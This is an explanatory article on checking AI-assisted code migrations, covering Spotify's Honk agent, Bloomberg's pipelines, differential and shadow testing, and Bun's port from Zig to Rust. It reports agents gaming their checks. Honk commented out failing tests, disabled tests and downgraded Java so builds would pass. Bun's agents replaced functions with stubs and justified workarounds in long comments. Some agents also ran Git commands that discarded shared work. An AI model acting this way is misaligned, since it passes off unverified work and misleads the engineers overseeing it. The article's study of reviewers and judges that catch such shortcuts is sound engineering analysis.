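Many verifiers also extract only the most relevant error messages, because a failed build can print thousands of lines, which would take up much of the model's context window. After a success, they return a short confirmation. Honk can run the verifiers any number of times while it works. All relevant verifiers run again at the end, and if one fails, Honk doesn't open a pull request.

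The verifiers originally ran only on Linux computers with x86 processors, but iPhone apps need a Mac to build. Spotify later moved the checks out of the agent's environment. InfoQ reports that Honk now uploads its changes to a separate branch and starts the same build systems that Spotify uses for other code. Honk opens a pull request only after these builds succeed.

This works only where teams have written good tests. In Anthropic's interview series *Office Hours*, Spotify's Niklas Gustavsson explains that teams used to see every change to their code, so some could be a little careless about automated tests. When Fleet Management began to merge most of its changes without showing them to the code's owners, Spotify had to require better tests, and Honk now benefits from them. Gustavsson says the company's quality metrics have stayed level while development has become much faster. He doesn't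 specify the metrics, so it is hard to know whether they would detect a small change in behavior.

### A model as judge

A build and a test run can't show whether an agent has done more than it was asked. Besides refactoring code and disabling tests unasked, Honk commented out failing tests and switched projects to an older version of Java so that they would build, as InfoQ reports. A build with fewer tests is more likely to pass, so the verifiers would sometimes have accepted such shortcuts.

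Spotify therefore added a judge, a language model that checked the diff against the original prompt after all the verifiers had finished. In December 2025, Spotify reported that across thousands of sessions, the judge had rejected about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected its work in half of these cases, so about one session in eight ended without an acceptable change.

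Spotify had not tested the judge itself, so these figures don't show how many of the rejections were justified. The company had removed the judge by the time two of its engineers spoke at the QCon conference in London in 2026. InfoQ reports that the judge had been too rigid and had blocked valid changes. As the models improved, Spotify found that including verification steps in the prompt was enough.

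Gustavsson gives a more favorable account. He recalls that the judge raised the share of successful pull requests from 20–30% to 80% in the early versions of Honk, and that Spotify removed the judge once the models no longer needed it. The two accounts are compatible if they refer to different periods. In late 2025, the judge led to a correction in only about an eighth of sessions, far too few to explain such a large increase. The judge probably helped more in the early versions because the agent was much weaker and made more mistakes.

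A judge that sees only the prompt and the diff would also have trouble noticing a missing edit. If Honk widened the toy ID and left the shift at 31, the diff would show a correct change from `int` to `long` and might not include the line with the shift. The judge could catch an agent that rewrote the whole badge function without being asked, but it would probably approve the version that loses the badge.

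### Bloomberg's rule

According to Corchero and colleagues, Bloomberg's Python pipeline verifies migrations with seven fixed rules, never with a model. Each rule is based on an error that recurred in earlier experiments. One detects old configuration that the agent should have removed, and another detects files that the agent copied when it should have linked to them. When a check fails, the pipeline gives the errors to the agent and lets it try again, up to three times. The pipeline adds any remaining warnings to the pull request description.

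Fixed rules have the same weakness as tests, since somebody has to think of each one, but they give the same answer every time. If engineers discover a new kind of error, they can add a rule for it and run it on every repository. With a model reviewer, they would have to change the prompt, and the model might then start to overlook something else.

Spotify reached a similar position by removing its judge and keeping the builds and tests. Google still asks a model whether each edit was necessary, but the model can only reject a change, not excuse it from the build or the tests. A wrong rejection leaves a developer some manual work, and a wrong approval doesn't reduce how much the file is tested. Bun, a JavaScript runtime, was ported from Zig to Rust with much greater use of model reviewers, which were told to look for faults in the port.

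### How far an error can travel

The same kind of check can give much more confidence in one migration than in another. Corchero and colleagues explain this by the depth of the feedback loop. A loop is deep if a mistake can pass through many later steps before any check can detect it, and shallow if the next check can detect it.

Bloomberg's C++ migration uses short feedback loops that run before the owning team receives a pull request. The schema immediately rejects extracted data in the wrong form, and the compiler catches most errors in the new build file. If the program builds but behaves differently, its unit tests may catch the difference.

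The Python migration is checked much more thoroughly. The agent first decides which packages a program needs. Bloomberg then builds the new package and runs command-line programs with `--help` before and after the migration to see whether they still start. It also compares the layout of the new package with that of the one in production. None of these checks can confirm that the agent chose the right packages.

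Suppose the toy store has a Python program that prints labels:

```python
args = parser.parse_args()   # with --help, the program stops here

if args.print_labels:
    import labels
    labels.print_all()
```

The module `labels` comes from an internal package called `toy-labels`, but the agent lists `warehouse-labels` instead. That package exists, so the build succeeds. With `--help`, the program prints its options and exits before it reaches the import, so the output is the same as before. The error appears only after the owning team has deployed the program and somebody prints a label. If `warehouse-labels` contains a module with the same name, the program may print labels in the wrong format instead of crashing.

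By then, the agent may have rearranged the source files and written the packaging configuration based on the wrong choice, so the migration has to start again. The owning team also takes the risk of trying the new version in production, which helps explain why teams merged far fewer of the Python changes than of the C++ ones.

Corchero and colleagues advise companies to estimate the depth of the loop before they invest in automating a migration. Companies can sometimes shorten the loop. One Bloomberg developer found a generated Python change useful but complained that it had broken some unit tests, which the pipeline had not run. Bloomberg now plans to run each project's own tests before it opens a pull request. This would catch the wrong package if a test prints a label. Otherwise, the pipeline needs another way to find out what the program loads when it runs.

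## Recovering behavior by running the old system

Bloomberg's `--help` check compares a program's output before and after the migration, but only for one input, on which the program does very little. With inputs that make the program do more, the same comparison can recover behavior that no test or document records. The old version supplies the expected results, so nobody has to work them out first.

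### Comparing old and new on the same input

In differential testing, engineers run the old and new versions on the same inputs, compare the outputs, and decide which differences to allow. In *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, Osmani (2026) recommends using random inputs or a sample of production traffic. He also recommends removing irrelevant differences, such as extra spaces, before the comparison and keeping a list of approved changes in behavior.

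Random inputs would quickly expose the toy store's missing badge. Half of all 32-bit numbers have the top bit set, and the wrong shift gives a different result for each of them. With ten random IDs, the chance of catching the error is 99.9%, whereas a programmer who tries only the ID 120 will miss it. Random inputs work less well when the input must be text in a particular format, such as a date, because random letters almost never form a valid one.

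A differential test would also find the zeros missing from the store's labels, whatever the model has done to the existing tests. For the ID 120, the old version prints `0000000120` and the new one prints `120`. But the old version can't supply expected outputs for the new, larger IDs, so engineers still need ordinary tests for anything the migration adds.

Some programs allow an exact comparison. The web browser Ladybird has its own JavaScript engine, which first translates each script into bytecode, a list of simple instructions. Kling (2026) used AI to port this translator from C++ to Rust and required both versions to produce identical bytecode. The port took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines. Kling found no regressions in 52,898 tests from a standard JavaScript suite and 12,461 of Ladybird's own, and also browsed the web with both versions running at once. Ladybird (2026)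 kept a setting for running both. Requiring identical bytecode is stricter than necessary, since different bytecode can have the same effect, but it means nobody has to decide which differences matter.

Error messages are often harder to match. In a port supervised by the programmer Ronacher, the agent gave up on every test that expected a failure, because the new language's messages could not match the old ones exactly. Ronacher had it compare the messages loosely instead. The tests remain useful this way, but a program that parses the old text, as the Couchbase user's applications did, could still break.

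### How a tolerance can hide a change

Programs that calculate with decimal numbers rarely agree to the last digit, so engineers set a tolerance, the largest difference they will accept. A tolerance that is too large can hide a real change in behavior.

Suppose a Fortran program calculates the density of gas in an underground store. It multiplies the pressure by 200 and divides by the temperature in kelvin, which it gets by adding 273 to the Celsius temperature. (The formula for a real gas is more complicated.) At a pressure of 72 and a temperature of 20 °C, this gives 14,400 / 293.

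The old program keeps about seven digits of each number, while its C++ replacement keeps about sixteen. This alone changes the last printed digit. A model that ports the code might also replace 273 with the more accurate 273.15 without being asked:

| Version | Density | Difference from the old program | Tolerance of 0.1% | Tolerance of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortran, adds 273 | 49.146759 | | | |
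| C++, adds 273 | 49.146758 | 0.000003% | passes | passes |
| C++, adds 273.15 | 49.121610 | 0.05% | passes | fails |

An exact comparison would reject even the faithful port. A tolerance of 0.1% would accept both ports, although the second would lower a reported million tonnes of stored gas by about 500 tonnes. The new constant is more accurate, but the program's developers may have adjusted other numbers until the results matched their measurements. In that case, correcting only this constant would make the forecasts worse.

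It is safer to base the tolerance on the rounding errors that the arithmetic should cause than on how precisely anyone needs the density. Nobody needs it more precisely than 0.1%, but the rounding errors here should be thousands of times smaller. The direction of the differences also helps, because rounding raises some results and lowers others, whereas adding 273.15 lowers the density at every temperature in the store.

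A tight tolerance is harder to use with long simulations. Each step uses the previous step's result, so a rounding error can grow until even a faithful port's final numbers visibly differ from the original's. Engineers can avoid this by comparing values at intermediate points, before the errors grow large.

### A Fortran simulator without tests

Mistral, a French AI company, used intermediate values to port 40,000 lines of a gas or oil reservoir simulator from Fortran 77 to C++ for a European energy operator. The simulator had no test suite, and its documentation was scattered across old PDFs and code comments. *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* is Mistral's account of its own project.

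Fortran 77 programs often keep their data in global memory that every part of the program can change. The team wanted C++ functions that receive their data explicitly, so the new code had a different structure, and comparing the two programs line by line would not have worked.

Before the port began, the team built tools to compare the two programs numerically. The operator's reservoir engineers chose critical points in the calculation. Agents then added code to the Fortran program to save its data at these points, and a test framework loaded the saved values into the C++ version. In one example, the Fortran program gave a gas density of 42.71834, and the matching C++ module had to produce the same number. Seven digits are enough to expose a change like the one from 273 to 273.15.

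The comparison still covers only the situations in which somebody saved a value, and Mistral's sample code shows how this can matter. The Fortran loop calculates the density in each reservoir cell from a table and, as printed, uses the same table row for every cell. The C++ function looks up the row that fits the pressure. For example, one row might start at a pressure of 50 with a density of 40 that rises by 0.8 per unit of pressure, and the next at a pressure of 100 with a density of 80 that rises by 0.9. If the loop always uses the first of these rows, both versions give 48 for a cell at a pressure of 60, but for a cell at 120 the Fortran code gives 96 and the C++ code gives 98. The listing is simplified, and the real simulator may choose its rows correctly, but a saved value from the cell at 60 alone could not show whether the two versions agree at 120.

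Code that reproduces the old system's numbers can also still be poor code. On the first attempt, Mistral gave each agent one Fortran subroutine and let the agents work alone for a week. The code worked, but it kept the global data and the old jumps from line to line, so it was hardly easier to maintain. A second attempt with planning, coding, testing and reviewing agents produced better code, but the agents got stuck on bugs. Finally, a person ran the coding, testing and reviewing agents one module at a time and stepped in when they stalled. Sfiligoi (2026), who converted a Fortran physics program of roughly 60,000 lines to C++ in a few months, also found language-model tools inadequate on their own.

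### Planting defects to test the tests

When the old and new versions agree on every test input, the port may be faithful, or the comparison may be too weak to find the differences. Engineers can find out by breaking the new version on purpose and rerunning the tests, which software researchers call mutation testing. In the toy store, they could change the badge's shift from 63 back to 31. If every test still passes, no test uses a flagged ID. In the gas example, changing 273 to 273.15 would show that a tolerance of 0.1% is too loose.

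Anthropic, also writing as a vendor, makes this a precondition in its guide to large migrations. Engineers first sort the existing tests into those that call the program from outside and those that depend on its internal functions, which won't exist in the new language. They rewrite the first group to run on both versions, and separate agents check that the rewritten tests are no weaker than the originals. The tests must then pass on the original program and fail on deliberately broken code. Bun had a large test suite in TypeScript, which was neither the old language nor the new one, so this step was much easier.

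Mike Krieger, who co-leads Anthropic Labs, had no such suite when he ported an internal Python tool to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Claude wrote a script that ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the results, and any change in behavior counted as a bug. An agent worked on each failing scenario until all seven passed. Claude then designed a larger set of tests, ran it for four nights and repaired what failed. According to Anthropic, this exposed small problems that the seven scenarios had missed and that nobody would have thought to list.

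Anthropic also offers a plugin for Claude Code that automates such a process. Turner (2026) describes its steps in *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* but doesn't test how well they work. Claude extracts rules about the program's behavior, with references to the source code, and a person approves a plan. After the rewrite, the plugin runs both versions on identical inputs, allowing decimal numbers to differ within declared tolerances. It also adds unusual inputs and plants defects to see whether the tests catch them. It then labels the result PROVEN, PARTLY PROVEN or NOT PROVEN, using the last if nothing ran, an output differs or a test fails.

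"Proven" is too strong a word for this, because the label means only that the two versions agreed on the inputs tried and that the tests caught the planted defects. A model that overlooks the top bit when porting the toy store may also overlook it when choosing which defects to plant. Anthropic's guide doesn't report how many planted defects such tests catch or how many real ones they miss.

### Real requests as test inputs

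Production traffic contains combinations of inputs that neither a programmer nor a model would think of. Engineers can record requests along with the old system's answers and replay them later against the new version. They can also mirror live traffic, which many call shadow mode. The new version receives a copy of each request while users still get the old version's answer, and engineers log each mismatch.

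If the toy store replays last week's recorded request for a toy's price, the answer may differ because the price has changed. Mirroring traffic avoids this problem because both versions can read the same price at nearly the same time.

The security company Reco used shadow mode to replace a program that evaluates JSONata, a language for searching and transforming JSON data. The original was in JavaScript, while the rest of Reco's system used Go. *We Rewrote JSONata with AI in a Day, Saved $500K/Year* (Barak, 2026) describes how an AI model took about seven hours to write 13,000 lines of Go that passed all 1,778 cases in the test suite. Reco then ran both versions on its own data for several days and fixed the edge cases that appeared. It switched to the new version after three consecutive days without a mismatch, by which time the new version had processed billions of events.

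JSONata suits this method because evaluating an expression only returns a value. The program can do it twice without changing anything else.

Barak also found cases where the Go version follows the language's specification and the JavaScript version doesn't. Reco has to decide whether to keep the old behavior in these cases, because one of its thousands of expressions may rely on the wrong result. The three days without a mismatch suggest that no expression relied on one during that period, unless Reco excluded these cases from the comparison.

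Datadog, a software monitoring company, compared two complete systems. Its Stream Router tells other programs where to write and read measurement data. The company moved it from a simple key-value database to a relational one, which can represent links between records. Wakim explains in *How we migrated a live routing system using AI-assisted refactoring* that engineers designed the new tables and had Claude and the coding tool Cursor translate the code one function at a time. The existing tests were the criterion for success. Broader tasks led to worse results, including calls to interfaces that didn't exist.

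Two independent instances then served the same requests, one using each database. A separate program compared their routing answers every 30 seconds for weeks before Datadog switched over. Wakim reports no incident during deployment. Comparing at intervals can miss a difference that lasts only a few seconds, but it will catch a route that stays wrong.

Google SRE's *Client-Transparent Migrations* defines a migration as transparent if the old and new systems behave the same in every way users can observe, for all existing traffic. Returning the same answers is not quite enough, because an answer that arrives ten seconds late can break a dependent even if every byte is right.

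### Requests that change something

Mirroring is harder when a request has side effects, which are changes outside the program. If both versions of the toy store process the same order, the customer pays twice and receives two parcels. Engineers could restrict the new version to reading data, but then they wouldn't test the code that takes orders.

Engineers can give the new version its own copy of the database and replace the payment and delivery services with stand-ins that record what the program tries to do. The comparison then covers the charge, the parcel and the new stock level as well as the page the customer sees. But the two databases can diverge. If the new version wrongly rejects an order for the last toy in stock, its database still shows one toy, and it will accept the next customer's order, which the old version rejects. One error has then produced two mismatches in the log.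 Order numbers and times also differ between two correct runs, so engineers have to exclude them or match them up.

The monitoring company Checkly had to solve these problems when it rewrote a JavaScript service in Go. The service, which handles about 92 million messages a day, receives the results of automatic checks on customers' websites, stores them, sends alerts and schedules retries. Checkly describes the work in *We Let AI Agents Rewrite a 92M-Message-a-Day Service in Go*.

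Before mirroring live messages, the engineers built test cases from production data, using every customer configuration and every kind of result from the previous 24 hours. They chose 24 hours because customers must schedule each check to run at least once a day. After removing duplicates, they ran the cases through the old service and saved its database and queue writes as goldens, which the new service had to match byte for byte.

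The tests used a real PostgreSQL database and simulated queues, so no alert reached a customer. They replaced identifiers and times that the service generated during a test with placeholders, and checked only that a value of the right type was present. With this tolerance, a retry scheduled for the wrong hour would pass unless another test checks the delay.

Claude Code wrote about 13,000 lines overnight with Anthropic's Fable model, after Checkly had discarded an earlier attempt with Opus. When Checkly moved its own accounts to the new service, retries began to fail almost immediately. The agent's code was correct for the simulated setup, which had three retry queues, one for each type of check. Production had up to 18 in each region, because the choice of queue also depended on priority and hosting.

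The recorded data was realistic, but the simulation of the system around the service was not. Checkly corrected the simulation, rewrote the retry code under human supervision and moved customers to the new service in groups. Customers reported some minor bugs, nearly all in edge cases that the tests hadn't covered, so Checkly's claim of "zero incidents" doesn't mean there were no regressions. While both services were running, every proposed change to either had to pass the same tests on both, which kept the old behavior available as a reference.

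### Runtime telemetry at Bloomberg

Bloomberg's Python migration used production records differently, to find out which libraries each program actually used. The pipeline needed this runtime telemetry, a record of how software runs in production, to package each program with its own libraries.

Corchero and colleagues collected information from 12 data sources, which fall into four groups. Only one group is telemetry, made up of logs from when the Python interpreter starts and traces of the modules that programs load. The others are package metadata, analysis of the source code's syntax tree, and build configuration. The pipeline compares the imports it finds in the source with the modules that production systems loaded:

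| In the source? | Loaded in production? | Likely explanation | What the pipeline does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The program uses it | Marks it as validated and adds the version available to the program in production |
| Yes | No | A conditional import, a test, or code that never runs | Passes it to the model without a fixed version |
| No | Yes | Usually a module that another library loads | Leaves it out |

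Telemetry could catch the wrong package in the toy store's label program, which the `--help` check misses. If somebody printed a label while Bloomberg's system was recording, the trace would contain the `labels` module. The pipeline could then look up `labels` in Bloomberg's company-wide table and find that `toy-labels` supplies it, so the agent would not have to guess.

Before Bloomberg added telemetry, the pipeline relied on the source code alone and treated conditional and test-only imports as firm requirements. The telemetry also revealed plugins, which a program loads by a name it reads while running. Suppose the store's delivery program reads the name of a parcel company from a configuration file and loads the module for that company:

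```python
carrier = importlib.import_module(config["carrier"])
```

The module's name doesn't appear in the source, so it falls into the table's last row, where the rule is to leave it out. That rule is usually right, but here the new package would build and start, then fail when the program tried to load the plugin. Corchero and colleagues report that the pipeline flagged repositories with such modules as needing more care.

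The startup logs showed which version of Python each program ran on and which of its scripts were used. The pipeline needed this information to choose the right target version and to keep the scripts that are started in production.

Versions also differed between clusters, which are groups of servers that run the same programs. For example, a program may accept any version of a library from 2.0 on but call a function added in 2.3. It works on a cluster with version 2.5 and fails on one with 2.1. The source code and the declared range are the same on both clusters, so only a record from each cluster can show the difference. Corchero and colleagues report that using the versions from each cluster eliminated this kind of failure.

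The team considers telemetry essential for packaging migrations, but they never ran the pipeline with and without it on the same repositories. They decided against this because of the cost and because the repositories belonged to live products. Their evidence is what they observed during pilot projects, so nobody knows how many failures the telemetry prevented. The plugin and cluster examples make a strong case that source code alone is not enough, but they don't show that all 12 sources were worth collecting.

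The benefit also depends on the migration. Bloomberg's C++ migration used no telemetry because a build file doesn't depend on what the program does in production. A module trace shows which code a program loaded, but not what that code returned. If the new package contains a version of the right library that rounds differently, the trace will look the same.

### Events that the recording misses

All of these methods can recover only behavior that occurs while the system is being observed. Reco's final test lasted three days, and Checkly's sample covered one day. A job that runs one day a year has an 8% chance of running during a randomly chosen 30-day period.

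High traffic doesn't solve this problem. If the toy store gets 100,000 requests a day and one in a million triggers a particular error, a three-day comparison has a 26% chance of including it. No number of requests in July will start the year-end job. Comparing Java 8 with Java 17 on live traffic in March would reveal the missing hyphens in the store's delivery dates, but the change from "Sep" to "Sept" wouldn't appear until the first delivery in September.

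Engineers can create some of these events themselves. They can set the clock to December 31, replay the input from last year's closing, or compare the two versions on every month of the year. Checkly used a tool that interrupts network connections to test what its service does, and what data it loses, when the database goes down. These methods work for events that somebody knows about, but they help less with a job that a former colleague wrote and that starts only after a bank holiday.

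Missing telemetry is especially easy to misread, because code that runs once a year looks the same in a month of records as code that never runs. Bloomberg's pipeline allows for this by passing imports that appear in the source but not in the traces to the model instead of deleting them. The model can then keep the library in the new package, but no production record confirms which version it should have, so that version may not get a real test until the next year-end run.

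## Replacing a runtime beneath its users: Bun's port from Zig to Rust

A test suite can serve the same purpose as recorded traffic if it covers enough of what users do. In May 2026, Bun's developers relied on their test suite when they had language models translate all of Bun's Zig code into Rust. Bun is a JavaScript runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. It also installs packages, runs tests, and bundles source files for the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month.

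Bun's users write JavaScript or TypeScript and never touch Bun's own code, so they had nothing to edit. But they had tested their programs on the Zig version, and those programs could rely on any of its behavior.

Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and uses it to run Claude Code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) is the most detailed account of the port. Sumner created Bun, now works at Anthropic, and did much of the port with a pre-release version of the company's model Claude Fable 5, so the account also promotes an Anthropic product. But it includes failures along with the code involved, which Amazon and Spotify did not publish for their migrations.

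### Memory bugs and a faithful copy

Bun combines two ways of managing memory. JavaScript has a garbage collector, which frees an object once no code can reach it. In Zig, programmers have to write the cleanup themselves wherever it is needed. If they forget, the program leaks memory. If they free the same memory twice, or use it after freeing it, the program can crash or corrupt its data. Sumner lists 13 such bugs that the team fixed in version 1.3.14, and calls this a small sample.

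Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, and the language runs cleanup code automatically when a value goes out of scope. But Sumner estimated that rewriting 535,496 lines of Zig by hand would take three engineers a year, during which Bun would get no new features or fixes. The team had planned to stay with Zig and enforce stricter coding rules instead.

Sumner then tried the rewrite with a model, though at first he didn't expect it to work. The plan was to port everything at once and keep the old structure, so that the Rust code would look like a mechanical translation of the Zig code. The team could make it more idiomatic later. Bun's tests were in TypeScript and ran against the finished program, so they worked for both versions without changes.

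### The guide and the first files

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a porting guide. The guide was 600 lines long, according to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, which quotes some of its rules. It prohibited agents from using Rust's standard functions for files, networking and processes, because Bun has its own code for these, and required them to keep the Zig version's callbacks instead of using Rust's `async` functions. Such rules help preserve behavior, since a standard function may handle errors or timing differently from the code it replaces.

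Rust also requires information about how long each piece of memory must stay valid, which Zig code doesn't specify. Agents traced how the program used each field of every data structure and proposed a lifetime for it. Two other agents checked each proposal, and the results went into a table that all later agents could read.

Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, some agents ran Git commands that set aside or discarded every agent's uncommitted changes, because they all shared a working folder. Sumner had Claude ban these commands in the agents' instructions, then spread the work over four copies of the repository with 16 agents each. At peak, the 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet.

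### Errors as a work queue

From then on, each stage took its tasks from a list of things that failed:

| Stage | Where the tasks came from |
|---|---|
| Port the files | 1,448 Zig files |
| Make the code compile | About 16,000 compiler errors |
| Make the program start | Crashes, grouped by Bun command |
| Pass the tests on one machine | Failing test files |
| Pass the tests on all six platforms | Test failures on the build servers |

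The compiler errors appeared after Sumner divided the code into about 100 crates, the units that Rust compiles separately. Zig had compiled everything as one unit, in which any file could depend on any other, but Rust doesn't allow circular dependencies between crates. Agents first had to decide where to move the code that caused them. The workflow then ran the compiler once per crate, saved the errors, and distributed them by file. Gergely reports that this stage took the agents about twelve hours, mostly overnight.

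Some agents made the code compile by replacing functions that had errors with stubs, which have the right name and types but don't do the work. In the toy store, a stub for `isNew` might always return false, so the code would compile but no toy would get a badge. The agents also began writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

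This correction took little effort because it changed the instructions for all the agents at once. But it targeted the comments, so a stub with a short comment or no comment could still get through, and then a test had to detect it.

Some of the tests start around 10,000 processes or write gigabytes to disk, and the machine crashed several times even after Sumner had limited the memory and processor time that each agent's tests could use. On the build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port on May 14, after the tests had passed on every platform.

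### Two reviewers for every author

After an agent wrote code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner calls this adversarial review because the reviewers' only job was to find reasons the code would fail. No agent both wrote and reviewed code.

Each reviewer ran in its own context window. Sumner reasons that a model tends to defend code it has just written, much as a person does. A reviewer with a separate context doesn't see the author's explanation of why the code is right. In the trial run, the reviewers compared each Rust file with its Zig original and the porting guide. For the bug below, the reviewer received only the diff and instructions to assume it was wrong.

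The bug was in code that closes a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. This is a shortened version:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(on_pipe_close)
}   // Rust frees the pipe's memory here
```

The `close` function only schedules the closing of the pipe, which a C library carries out a moment later. By then Rust has freed the pipe's memory, so the library uses memory that no longer belongs to it and then frees it a second time. The code compiles because Rust can't check what a C library does with a pointer. The reviewer proposed `Box::leak(pipe)`, which stops Rust from freeing the memory and leaves that to the library. Zig has no automatic cleanup, so a line-by-line comparison with the original would not show this error.

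Sumner shows three bugs that reviewers caught, but doesn't report how many they caught in total, how many of their objections were mistaken, or how many bugs a single reviewer would have missed. A separate context doesn't give a reviewer different knowledge, so if the model tends to overlook some difference between Zig and Rust, the author and both reviewers may all overlook it.

Unlike Spotify's judge, which could stop a change, Bun's reviewers passed their objections to another agent. A mistaken objection therefore wasted some computing time but did not block good code.

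### What the tests and the price cover

The port took 11 days from start to merge, with 6,778 commits. By Sumner's count, nobody skipped or deleted a test. These are the totals for three of the platforms:

| Platform | Assertions | Tests | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux, x64 | 1,386,826 | 60,624 | 4,174 |
| macOS, Arm | 1,259,953 | 58,850 | 4,175 |
| Windows, x64 | 1,007,544 | 57,337 | 4,173 |

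The assertion figures count each time a test compared a result, so one comparison in a loop that runs 100 times counts as 100. The number of tests is a better measure of how much behavior the suite covers. Even so, Bun's suite is far larger than most projects have.

At Anthropic's public prices, the models' work before the merge cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of Zig. This excludes Sumner's own work and the three months of fixes, security reviews and further development between the merge and the release. The team also added many features in those months, so some of their cost would have arisen without the port.

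Gergely thinks others can repeat the method, but only if they have a very thorough test suite and a motivated engineer who knows the code well, and are willing to spend a lot without knowing the result. Few of the systems that companies most want to replace have such a test suite.

### Four of the 19 regressions

By July 8, Sumner knew of 19 regressions from the port, all fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Sumner describes four in detail. The reasons the tests missed them are partly inference, because Sumner mostly explains the errors and not the gaps in the tests.

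#### The erased assertion

An assertion stops the program if something that the programmer takes for granted turns out to be false. In Bun's development server, one of them also did some work. In simplified form, the Zig and Rust versions looked like this:

```text
Zig:   assert(try graph.insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust:  debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);
```

The call inside the parentheses adds a file to the graph that the server uses for hot reloading, which updates a page in the browser as a programmer edits its code. The call returns the file's position, which the assertion checks. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call runs in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and release builds, the optimized versions that users install, skip everything inside it.

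The file therefore never entered the graph in release builds, and hot reloading failed for some React projects. In the Zig code, the insertion looked like part of a check, and nothing marked it as necessary.

Debug builds, which developers use while they work, still made the call, so this error can't occur in them. The agents ran at least some of their tests on debug builds. To catch the error, a test on a release build would also have needed a React page and a file that changed at the right moment. A simple script could have found the risk without running the code, by listing every `debug_assert!` that contains a function call.

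#### The odd trailing byte

The UTF-16 encoding stores text in units of two bytes. Bun's function `Blob.text()` can read UTF-16 data, which often starts with a two-byte marker. Suppose the marker is followed by the four bytes of "Hi" and one stray byte from a cut-off character. Bun's Zig code divided the number of remaining bytes, five, by two, rounded down to two units, and returned "Hi".

The port used a Rust library function that, for this conversion, accepts only an even number of bytes. Given five bytes, it stopped the entire process. If a server passed uploaded files to `Blob.text()`, one damaged file could crash the server. The team restored the old behavior by rounding the length down to an even number before converting.

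Nobody had promised that damaged text would produce a string. The Zig helper ignored the leftover last byte as a side effect of rounding, and the Rust function's name and types did not show that it behaved differently. Complete UTF-16 text always has an even number of bytes, so no number of tests with ordinary text could reveal the change.

#### The filename table

Bun keeps a single copy of each long filename in a table. When the first part of the table is full, Bun adds more entries in blocks. The Zig code calculated a block size of 2,048 names. An agent instead wrote 64, with a comment that this was a stand-in until "Phase B", a later stage of the port, but nobody replaced it.

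Sumner reports that this lowered the ceiling from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272. Both numbers fit a table that starts with 8,192 names and can add 4,095 blocks:

| Version | Names per block | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Zig | 2,048 | 8,192 + 4,095 × 2,048 = 8,394,752 |
| First Rust version | 64 | 8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272 |

Real projects reached the lower limit, and Bun crashed. The crash came from miscounting the last block by one, a mistake carried over from the Zig code. Zig's release builds for macOS and Linux did not check for out-of-bounds accesses, so they would have written past the end of the table, but hardly any project has the 8.4 million long filenames needed to trigger the error. Rust's release builds do check, so they stopped the program instead of corrupting its memory.

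Bun had never promised to handle any particular number of files. A test would have needed more than 270,272 long filenames to expose the problem, and nobody had reason to write one while the limit was 31 times as high. Searching the code for "Phase B" would have found the comment with much less effort, though the search might also have returned many others, because the porting guide told agents to leave notes for that phase.

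#### The color markers

Bun's programmers use markers such as `<r>` to control the color of text in the terminal. In Zig, the compiler replaced the markers in a message before the program inserted any values, so a package name containing `<r>` would have appeared unchanged.

The Rust function received the finished message and searched all of it for markers, including the values already inserted. The command `bun update -i` prints package names as clickable links, and each link ends with an invisible code whose last character is a backslash. This backslash now came directly before the `<r>` marker at the end of the message, so the function didn't recognize the marker, and the package `oxfmt` appeared in the list as `oxfmtr`.

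The old behavior depended on replacing the markers during compilation, and the calls looked almost the same in Zig and Rust. The tests probably missed the error because it appears only in an interactive menu with links, and only a test that compared the exact text would have detected one extra letter. The team turned the Rust function into a macro, which can again process the markers during compilation.

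A line in the porting guide, like the one about `Interval` in Google's prompt, could probably have prevented at least the error with the assertion. But someone has to know about a difference to write it down, and nobody has a reason to look for one between two functions that look alike.

### The test that failed because the parser improved

The port changed one unstated behavior that an existing test happened to depend on, so the change was found before the merge. Bun can read TOML, a configuration file format. The test gave it a file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another and expected an error.

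Each level of nesting uses some of the parser's stack, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The Zig version ran out of stack on this file and reported an error. Code compiled from Rust reuses more of its stack space, so the new parser reached the innermost table and returned the data.

The test was meant to check that deeply nested files don't crash Bun, and the new version didn't crash. But the test required an error at a depth of 25,000, and whether that error occurred depended on how much stack each function used. Sumner presents the result as an improvement and doesn't say how the team made the test pass. The statement that nobody skipped or deleted a test doesn't rule out that somebody raised the depth. Raising it would be reasonable, but a service that relied on the error to reject oversized files would now accept some of them.

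### The critics

The port drew criticism from the day people found the guide. In *Opinion on Bun's RIIR* (2026), a Bun user recalls that on May 5 Sumner said all of the code would very likely be thrown out. Nine days later, the code was in Bun's main branch. The user thought Bun had lost much of its users' trust as a result and decided to stay on version 1.3.3, the last release before Anthropic bought the company.

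#### Can the same tests justify a new version?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Zig's creator, Andrew Kelley, asks why a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Kelley has an interest in the matter too, since Bun was one of Zig's best-known users and used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation.

In the port, the tests were meant to show that Bun still behaved as before, and the Rust compiler was meant to prevent memory bugs, which tests often miss because the bugs depend on rare timing. This partly explains how developers could distrust the tests on memory bugs and still use them to compare behavior.

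But Kelley is right about behavior that neither of them checks. All four of the regressions above compiled and passed the tests. Nineteen regressions in 535,496 lines is a small number, about one per 28,000 lines, but it counts only those noticed by July.

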